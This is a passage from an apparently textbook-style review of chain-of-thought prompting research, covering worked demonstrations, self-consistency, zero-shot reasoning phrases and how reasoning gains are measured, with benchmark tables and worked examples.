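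Two peaks would be strong evidence against a single weight fitted by gradient descent. One peak at 10 would be harder to interpret, since a Bayesian reasoner that allows any multiplier would also answer 10. Researchers would have to look inside the model to settle that case. If the model uses gradient descent, its activations should contain an estimate of the multiplier that changes from layer to layer in proportion to the remaining error. Replacing that estimate with another value, say 3, should change the answers to all queries to match. The test would have to average over many orders of the demonstrations, because order has no effect in the exact form of either account. The studies of pretrained models described here compared overall outputs, similarity scores or fitted curves, and none tracked such an estimate through the layers of a large language model.

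## Chain-of-thought prompting with worked demonstrations

Most of the demonstrations described so far pair an input with only an answer. A worked demonstration also shows the steps between them. In chain-of-thought prompting, a developer puts a few worked demonstrations before the query, and the model then writes its own steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method under this name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

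Here is a word problem as a plain demonstration:

```
Problem: A baker has 7 loaves and bakes 3 more trays of 4.
How many loaves are there now?
Answer: The answer is 19.
```

The worked version changes only the answer:

```
Problem: A baker has 7 loaves and bakes 3 more trays of 4.
How many loaves are there now?
Answer: The baker starts with 7 loaves. 3 trays of 4 make 12.
7 + 12 = 19. The answer is 19.
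```

Wei and colleagues asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the demonstration in the prompt gave only a final answer, the model answered 27. When the demonstration also showed the reasoning steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

In the notation used earlier, each demonstration becomes a triple (x, r, y), where r is the written steps. For the query, the model first writes its own r and then an answer y, which can depend on r because r is already in the text.

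### Neighbouring techniques

A model writes its tokens in order, so an explanation that follows an answer cannot change that answer, even though it looks similar to a chain of thought. When a reply gives an answer, explains it, finds a mistake and gives a new answer, the first answer is direct and the second follows a chain of thought.

A developer can also split a task into sub-problems and send them to the model one at a time, building each new prompt from the last reply. A program or a person can then correct a result before the next call. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes the whole solution in one reply, so an early mistake stays in the text that later steps build on.

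Chain-of-thought prompting uses the prompt to get a model to write out a chain of thought, whereas a reasoning model writes long ones because of its training, whatever the prompt contains. The next section covers instructions such as "Let's think step by step", which do this without demonstrations.

### Forerunners

Researchers trained models on written reasoning steps before they prompted for them. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) built a dataset of 100,000 algebra word problems with short derivations in words and formulas, and used the derivations to guide models towards the answer. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" while adding long numbers or predicting a program's output. They also reported gains from few-shot prompts, so prompting for steps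 was not entirely new when Wei and colleagues extended it in 2022 from calculation and code to problems in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues used only a handful of written solutions, instead of the thousands that training had needed.

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad, which stores results for later steps to reuse, from a chain of thought, in which values simply appear one after another. The difference is one of degree, since the last step of the baker's solution reuses the 12 from the step before.

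### Eight worked demonstrations

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked demonstrations by hand, without tuning them, and used the same eight on four benchmarks of arithmetic word problems. The hardest of these benchmarks was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that take several steps. A fifth benchmark, which is multiple choice, had its own set of four demonstrations. The comparison prompt contained the same problems with only their final answers. The study tested five families of models, which were Google's LaMDA and PaLM, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Codex, and UL2, which has 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote a single reply to each problem by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token.

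The results in this section are historical. Current frontier models solve nearly every GSM8K problem without demonstrations, and the other benchmarks used here no longer distinguish between strong models. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Plain demonstrations | Worked demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
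| InstructGPT | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM, with eight examples in its prompt, beat the previous best score of 55%, which came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model trained to check its solutions.

The gain from worked demonstrations depended on how many steps a problem needed. On a set of one-step problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without worked steps in the demonstrations. On a set of multi-step problems from the same benchmark, worked steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Outside arithmetic, the results were mixed. Worked demonstrations raised PaLM's accuracy from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, but lowered text-davinci-002's score from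 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of commonsense questions.

Worked demonstrations also helped models solve problems longer than those in the demonstrations. In one artificial task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". After demonstrations with two-word names only, the largest PaLM was right on 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. With plain demonstrations, it failed at both lengths.

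Small models did not gain on GSM8K, and most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with worked demonstrations than with plain ones. They wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often repeated themselves without reaching a scorable answer. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, but it looks less definite in their own results. With worked demonstrations, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its GSM8K score, and the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 55.1% to 75.2% on the sports questions.

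Wei and colleagues examined wrong solutions for clues to what larger models did better. Of 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, 20 reflected a misunderstanding of the problem, 18 left out a step and 7 had other errors. The largest PaLM solved a substantial share of the problems in each group. Arithmetic errors mattered less, since using a program to recompute every equation in the largest PaLM's chains raised its GSM8K score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

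### How much the wording matters

Two more of the researchers wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, making three sets. With the largest LaMDA model, these sets scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, against 6.5% for demonstrations without worked solutions. A deliberately terse set of solutions scored 11.1%, and three sets drawn at random from the benchmark's training data scored about 12.6%.

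The order of the demonstrations had large effects on early classification prompts but made little difference here. Across five orders, LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The exception was a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it. Accuracy was 99.6% with one author's solutions and 71.4% with another's, and the second set had a standard deviation of 11.1 points across orders. Because the answer is always yes or no, Wei and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from the label biases that Zhao and colleagues had found in GPT-3.

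Some tasks needed the steps to be written in a particular way. Two of the researchers could not write a worked prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

### Three controls

Worked demonstrations might help in ways that have little to do with reasoning in words. Wei and colleagues tested three such explanations by changing what the demonstrations showed between the problem and the answer.

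- *Equation only.* The model wrote just the equation and then the answer. If the benefit came from setting up the right sum, this should be enough.
- *Dots.* The model wrote a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. If the benefit came from extra computation before the answer, since every token takes another pass through the network, dots should help too.
- *Reasoning after the answer.* The prompt contained the same solutions, but each came after its answer. If the solutions only brought relevant knowledge to the surface, their position should not matter.

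The table gives LaMDA's accuracy, in per cent, on the four benchmarks that shared the eight demonstrations.

| What comes before the answer | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Nothing (reasoning after the answer) | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Full worked steps | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

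Equations alone gave most of the benefit of full reasoning steps on SVAMP and ASDiv, where problems are short enough to turn directly into an equation, but none on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA's equation, 4 + 20 × 0.25, applied the 25% to the minutes instead of the points. The equation happens to equal the correct answer, 9, but LaMDA miscalculated it as 6. With full steps, it first calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then added 4.

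Demonstrations with dots in place of the reasoning, or with the reasoning after the answer, did about as well as demonstrations with neither. The second result is more informative because those demonstrations contained exactly the same solutions as the chain-of-thought prompt. Having the solutions in the prompt was therefore not enough, and the model had to write its steps before committing to an answer. The dots are a weaker test because there were fewer of them than there are tokens in a full solution, at least on long problems, and the model had never been trained to use rows of dots for computation. A later section returns to such filler tokens.

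### Self-consistency

A model can reach the right answer by several routes, and greedy decoding follows only one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a simple remedy:

1. Give the model the usual prompt with worked demonstrations.
2. Sample many replies, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so that the chains differ.
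3. Discard the chains, keep the final answers, and return the most common one.

The vote estimates the total probability of each answer over all the chains that lead to it:

p(y | prompt) = Σ p(r, y | prompt), summed over all chains r

The most probable single chain need not lead to the most probable answer. In one of the GSM8K problems, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's greedy reply subtracted only the 20 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. Suppose the probabilities were these:

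| Chain | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 − 20 = 40 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 = 25 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Many other chains, each with its own wrong answer | 0.25 | scattered |

The most likely chain ends in 40, but the chains ending in 25 have a total probability of 0.45. Out of 40 sampled chains, about 18 should end in 25 and about 12 should end in 40, so the vote usually picks 25. If the two totals were swapped, the vote would usually pick the wrong answer, 40. Self-consistency therefore helps when a model's correct solutions agree and its errors lead to many different answers.

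With 40 chains per question, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for the largest PaLM model and from 60.1% to 78.0% for code-davinci-002. Weaker models gained less. UL2, for example, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. The single-chain scores differ slightly from those of Wei and colleagues. Code-davinci-001, an earlier version of code-davinci-002, scored only 14.6% with a single chain. Wang and colleagues list both versions at 175 billion weights, so the benefit a model gets from worked demonstrations depends on its training as well as its size.

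Taking a vote over 40 sampled chains of thought raised LaMDA's score from 17.1% to 27.7%, while a vote over 40 different orders of the demonstrations raised it to 19.2%. Sampling many chains and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability also helped less than voting. PaLM gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so these were a poor guide to correctness. The share of chains that agreed on an answer was a better guide and tracked accuracy closely enough to serve as a rough measure of confidence.

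On some tasks, reasoning steps lowered accuracy, and voting made up for the loss. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with plain demonstrations, 81.0% with worked ones and 88.4% with a vote over chains. Voting uses 40 replies instead of one, though five or ten bring most of the gain. It requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays or open-ended advice.

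### Demonstrations with wrong steps

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested whether demonstrations with wrong steps make a model worse at solving problems. The solutions in all eight arithmetic demonstrations were rewritten so that the reasoning was invalid but the final answers stayed correct. In one problem, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one notes that one sister has 10 more than the other, adds 10 to 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

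They also damaged valid solutions in other ways. They shuffled the numbers and sentences in some. They made others irrelevant by changing the numbers and the story, so that the chocolate problem had a solution about the length of someone's hair. The table gives percentage accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems. Text-davinci-003 succeeded text-davinci-002, and Flan-PaLM is a PaLM model whose instruction tuning included worked solutions to problems like these.

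| Steps in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Shuffled | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Invalid steps lowered the first three models' scores by 3 to 9 points, and shuffled steps lowered them by 13 to 25. Irrelevant steps removed more or less all of the gain. For Flan-PaLM, the kind of steps made no difference as long as the demonstrations contained some.

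Valid logic in the demonstrations helps, but much less than one would expect if the model were learning the method from them. Wang and colleagues summarise the first result by saying that invalid steps keep 80–90% of the performance, but that is a share of the total score, which includes what the model could do without any steps. With invalid steps, text-davinci-002 kept 24.1 of the 33.1 points it gained from valid ones, or 73%. Wang and colleagues also note that invalid demonstrations sometimes succeeded where valid ones failed, and take this as a sign that validity has little to do with the quality of the answers. But the model solved 134 problems only with valid demonstrations and 62 only with invalid ones, too large a difference to be chance.

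One objection was that these tasks were few and fairly easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded by testing Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 varied tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They wrote three invalid demonstrations per task. One used the false rule that English does not permit double negatives to turn "not not True" into "not True". Averaged over the tasks, Codex did best with valid steps, slightly worse with invalid ones, and worst with demonstrations that gave only answers. The experiment used one model and one set of invalid demonstrations, and the ranking varied from task to task.

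They also found that three of the tasks' published demonstrations, which earlier researchers had used as valid, contained errors. One solution included −61 × −3 = 123, where −61 should have been −41. Nobody had noticed the errors, which is some evidence that a model can do well with a flawed solution in its prompt.

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) separately altered the numbers, equations and words in worked solutions. They mainly used the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which scored 10.1% on GSM8K with plain demonstrations and 27.4% with worked ones. It scored 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in the demonstrations, and 24.4% when the equations were false, as in 5 + 3 = 7. With only the equations and no words, it scored 10.0%. When the solutions mentioned different people and objects from the questions, such as cookies instead of toys, it scored 16.6%. The Greek-letter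 result is weak evidence about the effect of invalid reasoning, as Wang and colleagues note, because the questions changed along with the solutions and most of the solutions were still correct.

### What follows from these results, and what does not

For these tasks and models, correct logic in the demonstrations mattered less than having steps that were relevant to the problem and came in a sensible order. A model trained on large amounts of text has already been exposed to a lot of school arithmetic, so the demonstrations mostly show it that it should write a solution, what a solution looks like, and that the answer goes at the end. This is closer to task recognition than to task learning. Wang and colleagues also point out that if the task is to produce invalid solutions like the ones shown, the models failed at it, much as small models ignored flipped labels.

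The models still wrote sound solutions after researchers corrupted the demonstrations, so the results don't imply that a model's own steps can be wrong. When text-davinci-002 got the right answer after invalid demonstrations, its own steps were almost always valid. With ordinary demonstrations, Wei and colleagues also found faulty reasoning in only one or two of 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA (their main text and appendix give different counts). Accuracy fell sharply when irrelevant demonstrations did change what text-davinci-002 wrote. In 15 of 20 replies examined, it wrote about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers on buses. Whether an answer depends on the steps before it is a separate question, covered in a later section.

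Errors in demonstrations can sharply reduce accuracy, as Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found with the sports questions. Each demonstration names the player's sport, names the sport that the activity belongs to, and answers yes if they match. When they put in the wrong sport, PaLM's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, far below the 71.1% it reached with plain demonstrations and slightly below guessing. A false equation still shows that the task is arithmetic, but in the sports questions the two facts and their match are the whole procedure, so a wrong fact next to an unchanged answer may demonstrate a different rule.

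The same concern applies to any procedure absent from a model's training data, such as a company's own way of calculating a refund. The worked steps may then be the model's only source for the rule, and none of these experiments tested that case.

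## Zero-shot reasoning prompts

Wei and colleagues' worked demonstrations led models to write out their steps, but someone had to write the solutions first. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a single sentence, "Let's think step by step", had much of the same effect. A zero-shot reasoning prompt is an instruction of this kind given without solved examples, so it counts as in-context learning only in the widest of the three senses described at the start.

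### Two prompts for each problem

The method runs the model twice:

1. The researchers put the problem into a template and place "Let's think step by step." at the start of the answer.
2. The model continues from there by greedy decoding and writes its reasoning.
3. The researchers join the first prompt, the reasoning and a closing phrase that suits the type of answer, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".
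4. The model continues again, and a program takes the first number in the reply as the answer.

For the baker's problem from the previous section, the second prompt might be:

```
Problem: A baker has 7 loaves and bakes 3 more trays of 4.
How many loaves are there now?
Answer: Let's think step by step. The baker starts with 7 loaves.
3 trays of 4 make 12. 7 + 12 = 19.
Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is
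```

Worked demonstrations need only one run because they also show the model how to end its reply. The phrase comes after "Answer:", so a base model continues it as the start of an answer rather than responding to it as a request.

### Gains and failures

Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models, with 0.3 billion to 540 billion weights, on 12 sets of questions. The table gives text-davinci-002's percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of 600 arithmetic problems.

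| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight plain demonstrations | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two worked demonstrations | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight worked demonstrations | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On both benchmarks, the phrase alone gave about four fifths of the gain from eight worked demonstrations. With the phrase, the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 43.0%, compared with 56.9% with worked demonstrations. Voting over sampled chains of reasoning narrowed that gap, with 70.1% for the phrase and 74.4% for the demonstrations. Small models gained little from either method.

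The phrase also works unchanged on different tasks, while worked demonstrations have to match the task. text-davinci-002 scored only 27.0% on MultiArith problems when the prompt's worked examples were commonsense questions.

The phrase did not help on every task. It made little difference on two sets of simple arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a set of commonsense questions, where the model often named several options when only one could be right.

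Some of the reported gains depend on the closing phrase used to extract the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the reasoning prompt seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below what guessing would score, which suggests that many of the baseline replies contained no readable yes or no. With the plainer closing phrase "The answer is", the baseline scored 54.3% and the reasoning prompt 52.3%. The same change cut the gain on coin-flip questions from 79 points to 34. The arithmetic gains hardly changed.

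### Sixteen phrases

To find out which words mattered, the researchers tried 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002, which scored 17.7% with no phrase.

| Kind | Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Instructive | First, | 77.3 |
| Instructive | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Instructive | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
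| Instructive | Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
| Instructive | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Instructive | Let's think | 57.5 |
| Instructive | Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| Instructive | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Misleading | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
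| Misleading | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7 |
| Misleading | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| Irrelevant | Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| Irrelevant | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

None of the irrelevant phrases beat the bare problem, so extra words alone did not help. A phrase could help without asking for reasoning. "First," makes no request, yet the model solved only about eight fewer problems with it than with the best phrase. Worked solutions often begin that way. The result for the phrase that asks for an incorrect answer is hard to interpret, because a model that obeyed it would write steps and still score badly.

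### Searching for better phrases

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) automated the search for a better reasoning prompt in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They had text-davinci-002 solve problems using "Let's think step by step" and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. A program then searched for the prompt starting with "Let's" that made those solutions most likely. The best began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and went on to give the reason, which was to make sure of the correct answer. On MultiArith it scored 82.0%, against 78.7% for the original phrase, and on GSM8K it scored 43.0%, against 40.7%.

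In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes new prompt phrases based on the scores of earlier ones. Its prompt lists the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, from worst to best, along with three sample problems. At each step it writes eight new phrases, and a second model tests them on 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems. When the second model was the base model PaLM 2-L, the best phrase was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2% on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the original "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no phrase.

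Most of the other top phrases, such as "Break this down." (79.9%), did not mention steps. Phrases with similar meanings did not always get similar scores. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines that phrase with the original, scored 49.4%. The phrase from Zhou and colleagues' search scored 58.8% on PaLM 2-L, well below the original, which it had beaten on text-davinci-002. How well a phrase works therefore depends partly on the model.

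### A hidden ability, or a different kind of text?

Kojima and colleagues took their results as a sign that large models have broad reasoning abilities that ordinary prompts leave unused. A more modest explanation is that a language model continues text in the way it began. The model learns to answer immediately from training text in which short answers directly follow questions, and to write out its working from solutions that open with "First," or "Let's". On this view, adding "Let's think step by step" only makes the model more likely to write out its working.

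The phrase doesn't change the model's weights, so both explanations imply that the model could already produce the steps. If the phrase unlocks general reasoning, paraphrases should work about equally well, and the gain should be about as large on unfamiliar tasks. If it instead leads the model to produce text that resembles worked solutions, any opening typical of such text should help, whatever it means, and the gain should shrink on problems that rarely appear with worked solutions in the training text.

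The results on wording support the second explanation. In one of Yang and colleagues' searches, the opening "Let's do it:" scored 75.1% on the sample of training problems, although it does not mention thinking or steps. Zhou and colleagues' method searches directly for the wording that makes correct reasoning most probable.

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave base models only a question, with no reasoning prompt, and changed only the choice of the answer's first token. They started a reply from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily. One question asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% as much. PaLM-2 L's greedy reply was "$60.00", but the reply that started from the tenth most probable token worked through the calculation and reached the correct $64.

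To choose among the replies without knowing the answer, they measured the model's confidence in each final answer:

confidence = average over the answer's tokens of (probability of the most likely token − probability of the second most likely token)

The $60.00 reply scored 0.029, and the reply that worked through the problem scored 0.994. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident of the ten replies contained written reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on the whole GSM8K test set.

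| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over ten ordinary samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Most confident of ten first tokens | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| "Let's think step by step", greedy | 17.5 | 75.1 |

Ordinary sampling helped little because the models nearly always began with a direct answer. They could already produce worked solutions, but the openings of those solutions were less probable than the opening of a direct answer.

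However, this ability was uneven. On questions about a coin that two people may or may not flip, choosing among first tokens raised PaLM-2 L's accuracy from 70% to 94%. With three people, accuracy rose only from 53% to 57%, because the model wrote out the steps but lost track of the coin's state. On long arithmetic expressions, the model tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. On the sports questions, where worked demonstrations spell out the whole procedure, the method made no real difference (58.8% against 58.0%). Wang and Zhou conclude that prompts mostly bring out reasoning the model already had, but that the model does learn something from worked demonstrations on artificial tasks.

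This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the right words bring out a general reasoning ability the model already has, but it is also too strong to claim that the phrase changes only the kind of text the model writes. Small models can write text that looks like working and still get the answers wrong. The phrase leads the model to write a worked solution, and whether this helps depends on how well the model can carry out each step.

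The wording of the prompt may also have an effect of its own. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) asks models to give the answer first and justify it afterwards, so any improvement in the answer must come from the instruction rather than from written reasoning. In the earlier test with LaMDA, demonstrations that put the reasoning after the answer brought no gain.

### Demonstrations and plans built on the phrase

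A model can use the phrase "Let's think step by step" to write its own worked demonstrations. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) begins by finding the questions most similar to each query and having text-davinci-002 solve them with the phrase. The model then repeated mistakes from these demonstrations. When a query asked how long a chef needs to cook "the rest" of some potatoes, the model calculated the time for all the potatoes, as it had in the similar questions. Of 128 MultiArith problems that the model got wrong with the phrase alone, it still got 46.9% wrong with similar demonstrations and 25.8% wrong with random ones. Using similar questions worked on two other benchmarks, where the demonstrations came with solutions from the training data.

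Their remedy, Auto-CoT, is to spread the demonstrations out:

1. An encoder turns all the test questions into vectors, and a program sorts them into, typically, eight clusters of similar questions.
2. In each cluster, the program starts with the most central question and has the model solve it with the phrase.
3. It keeps the first question of at most 60 tokens whose solution has at most five steps.
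4. The chosen questions and solutions become the demonstrations for every query.

If the model's errors concentrate in one cluster, only about one in eight of Auto-CoT's demonstrations will be wrong. Auto-CoT scored 92.0% on MultiArith and 47.9% on GSM8K, against 91.7% and 46.9% for handwritten demonstrations. These differences are too small to show that it is better, but it removes the need to write demonstrations by hand. Auto-CoT needs a batch of test questions in advance, although a variant builds up its demonstrations as questions arrive.

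*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 GSM8K problems that GPT-3 had attempted with the original phrase. GPT-3 got 46 wrong: 27 by misunderstanding the problem, 12 by skipping a step and 7 by miscalculating. The paper's replacement prompt tells the model to understand the problem and "devise a plan", then carry out the plan step by step. A longer version also tells it to pick out the relevant numbers and take care over intermediate results. Over six arithmetic benchmarks, text-davinci-003 averaged 70.4% with the original phrase, 72.9% with the planning prompt, 76.7% with the longer version and 77.6% with worked demonstrations. On GSM8K the longer version gained only 2.9 points over the original phrase. That may be because most errors there were misunderstandings, which a plan based on the same misreading would not correct.

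### Why the phrase matters less now

"Let's think step by step" helped most with models that would otherwise answer immediately, a habit that later training has largely removed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it added 38 points to the accuracy of the base model PaLM 2-L but only 8 to that of text-bison, an instruction-tuned model from the same family that already scored 56.8% without it. Wang and Zhou likewise found that, with greedy decoding and no phrase, the instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L scored 67.8% on GSM8K, against 34.8% for the base version. Trying more first tokens also helped the tuned model less, because its worked solutions already ranked near the top among its possible outputs.

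According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), instruction-tuned models now write out reasoning steps without being asked because their training data contain so many worked solutions. Reasoning models do this even more, since their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. Telling such a model how to reason could even interfere with the approach it has learned.

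OpenAI has changed its advice accordingly. Its *Reasoning best practices* says that reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini need different prompts from models such as GPT-4.1. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company advised against "think step by step" for its o-series because those models are already trained to reason that way. For GPT-5.5, a later model though no longer its newest, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome, the criteria for success and the form of the output, and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

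That last piece of advice is about prescribing a procedure, not making a general request to think. Its exception covers private rules, such as the refund calculation mentioned earlier.

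## How much step-by-step prompting helps, and how the gain is measured

A model that writes out its working unprompted gains little from a step-by-step prompt, and it also makes the gain harder to measure. Researchers define the gain as a difference:

gain = accuracy with chain of thought − accuracy of direct answers

If a model solves 90% of a set of problems with a reasoning prompt and 50% when it answers directly, the gain is 40 percentage points. This comparison measures the full gain only if the direct answers contain no written reasoning, and a newer model may work through a problem even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Suppose the model does this on 80% of the problems and solves 90% of those, as it would with the reasoning prompt, and 50% of the rest. Its accuracy when asked for the answer alone is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and the measured gain falls from 40 points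 to 8.

### Mathematics, symbols and everything else

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, making 1,218 comparisons in all. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. The researchers do not count that difference as a success because written reasoning takes more computation. They argue that a fair comparison would spend the same amount of computation on direct answers, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

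They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. For the baseline without step-by-step reasoning, they told the models to answer immediately and checked that the answer came early in the replies. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It gave little or no gain on commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension tasks. Adding worked demonstrations did not change this pattern.

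They call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic or logic. "12 × 4" is symbolic, but a commonsense question about where on a river a person could fill an upright cup on a sunny day is not. Some problems fall in between, such as a set of murder mysteries with a formal rule that the murderer is whoever had the motive, the means and the opportunity. Working out who had a motive still takes common sense. Step-by-step prompting produced moderate gains on these mysteries.

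Step-by-step prompting also improved accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions that covers general knowledge. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones. The equals sign is a good marker of calculation, but it often appears only in the reply, so users cannot always use it to predict whether reasoning will help. The researchers found no feature that predicted gains on the remaining questions.

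Another experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models first wrote a plan for a mathematics or logic problem, as a short Python program or a list of logical formulas. They then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a program that computed the answer. On many of the datasets and models, having a plan accounted for little of the gain from chain of thought, and the models also had to work through the plan to get most of it. In most settings, the external program did better than the models working step by step. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly with carrying out and keeping track of calculations, which ordinary software does more reliably.

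### Requested and forced answers

Sprague and colleagues asked for direct answers, as most researchers do. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 had done nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. They compared two kinds of direct answer:

- For a requested answer, the prompt asks for the final answer only, without any working.
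- For a forced answer, the evaluator also writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens.

The study tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K and on 398 competition problems from MATH-500, and 28 of them on BIG-Bench Hard. With any built-in reasoning mode switched off, it used 24 prompt templates and added "Let's think step by step" for the chain-of-thought condition.

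Many models kept reasoning when asked for the answer alone. The researchers counted an answer to such a request as long if it ran past 16 tokens. On average, 43% of a model's answers were long on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% between models. Length is an imperfect sign of reasoning. A language model that read a sample of the answers found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short ones and in 44% to 68% of the long ones, depending on the benchmark. Most of the other long answers added text without reasoning, such as a restatement of the question.

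The long answers were also much more accurate than forced answers. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% with chain of thought.

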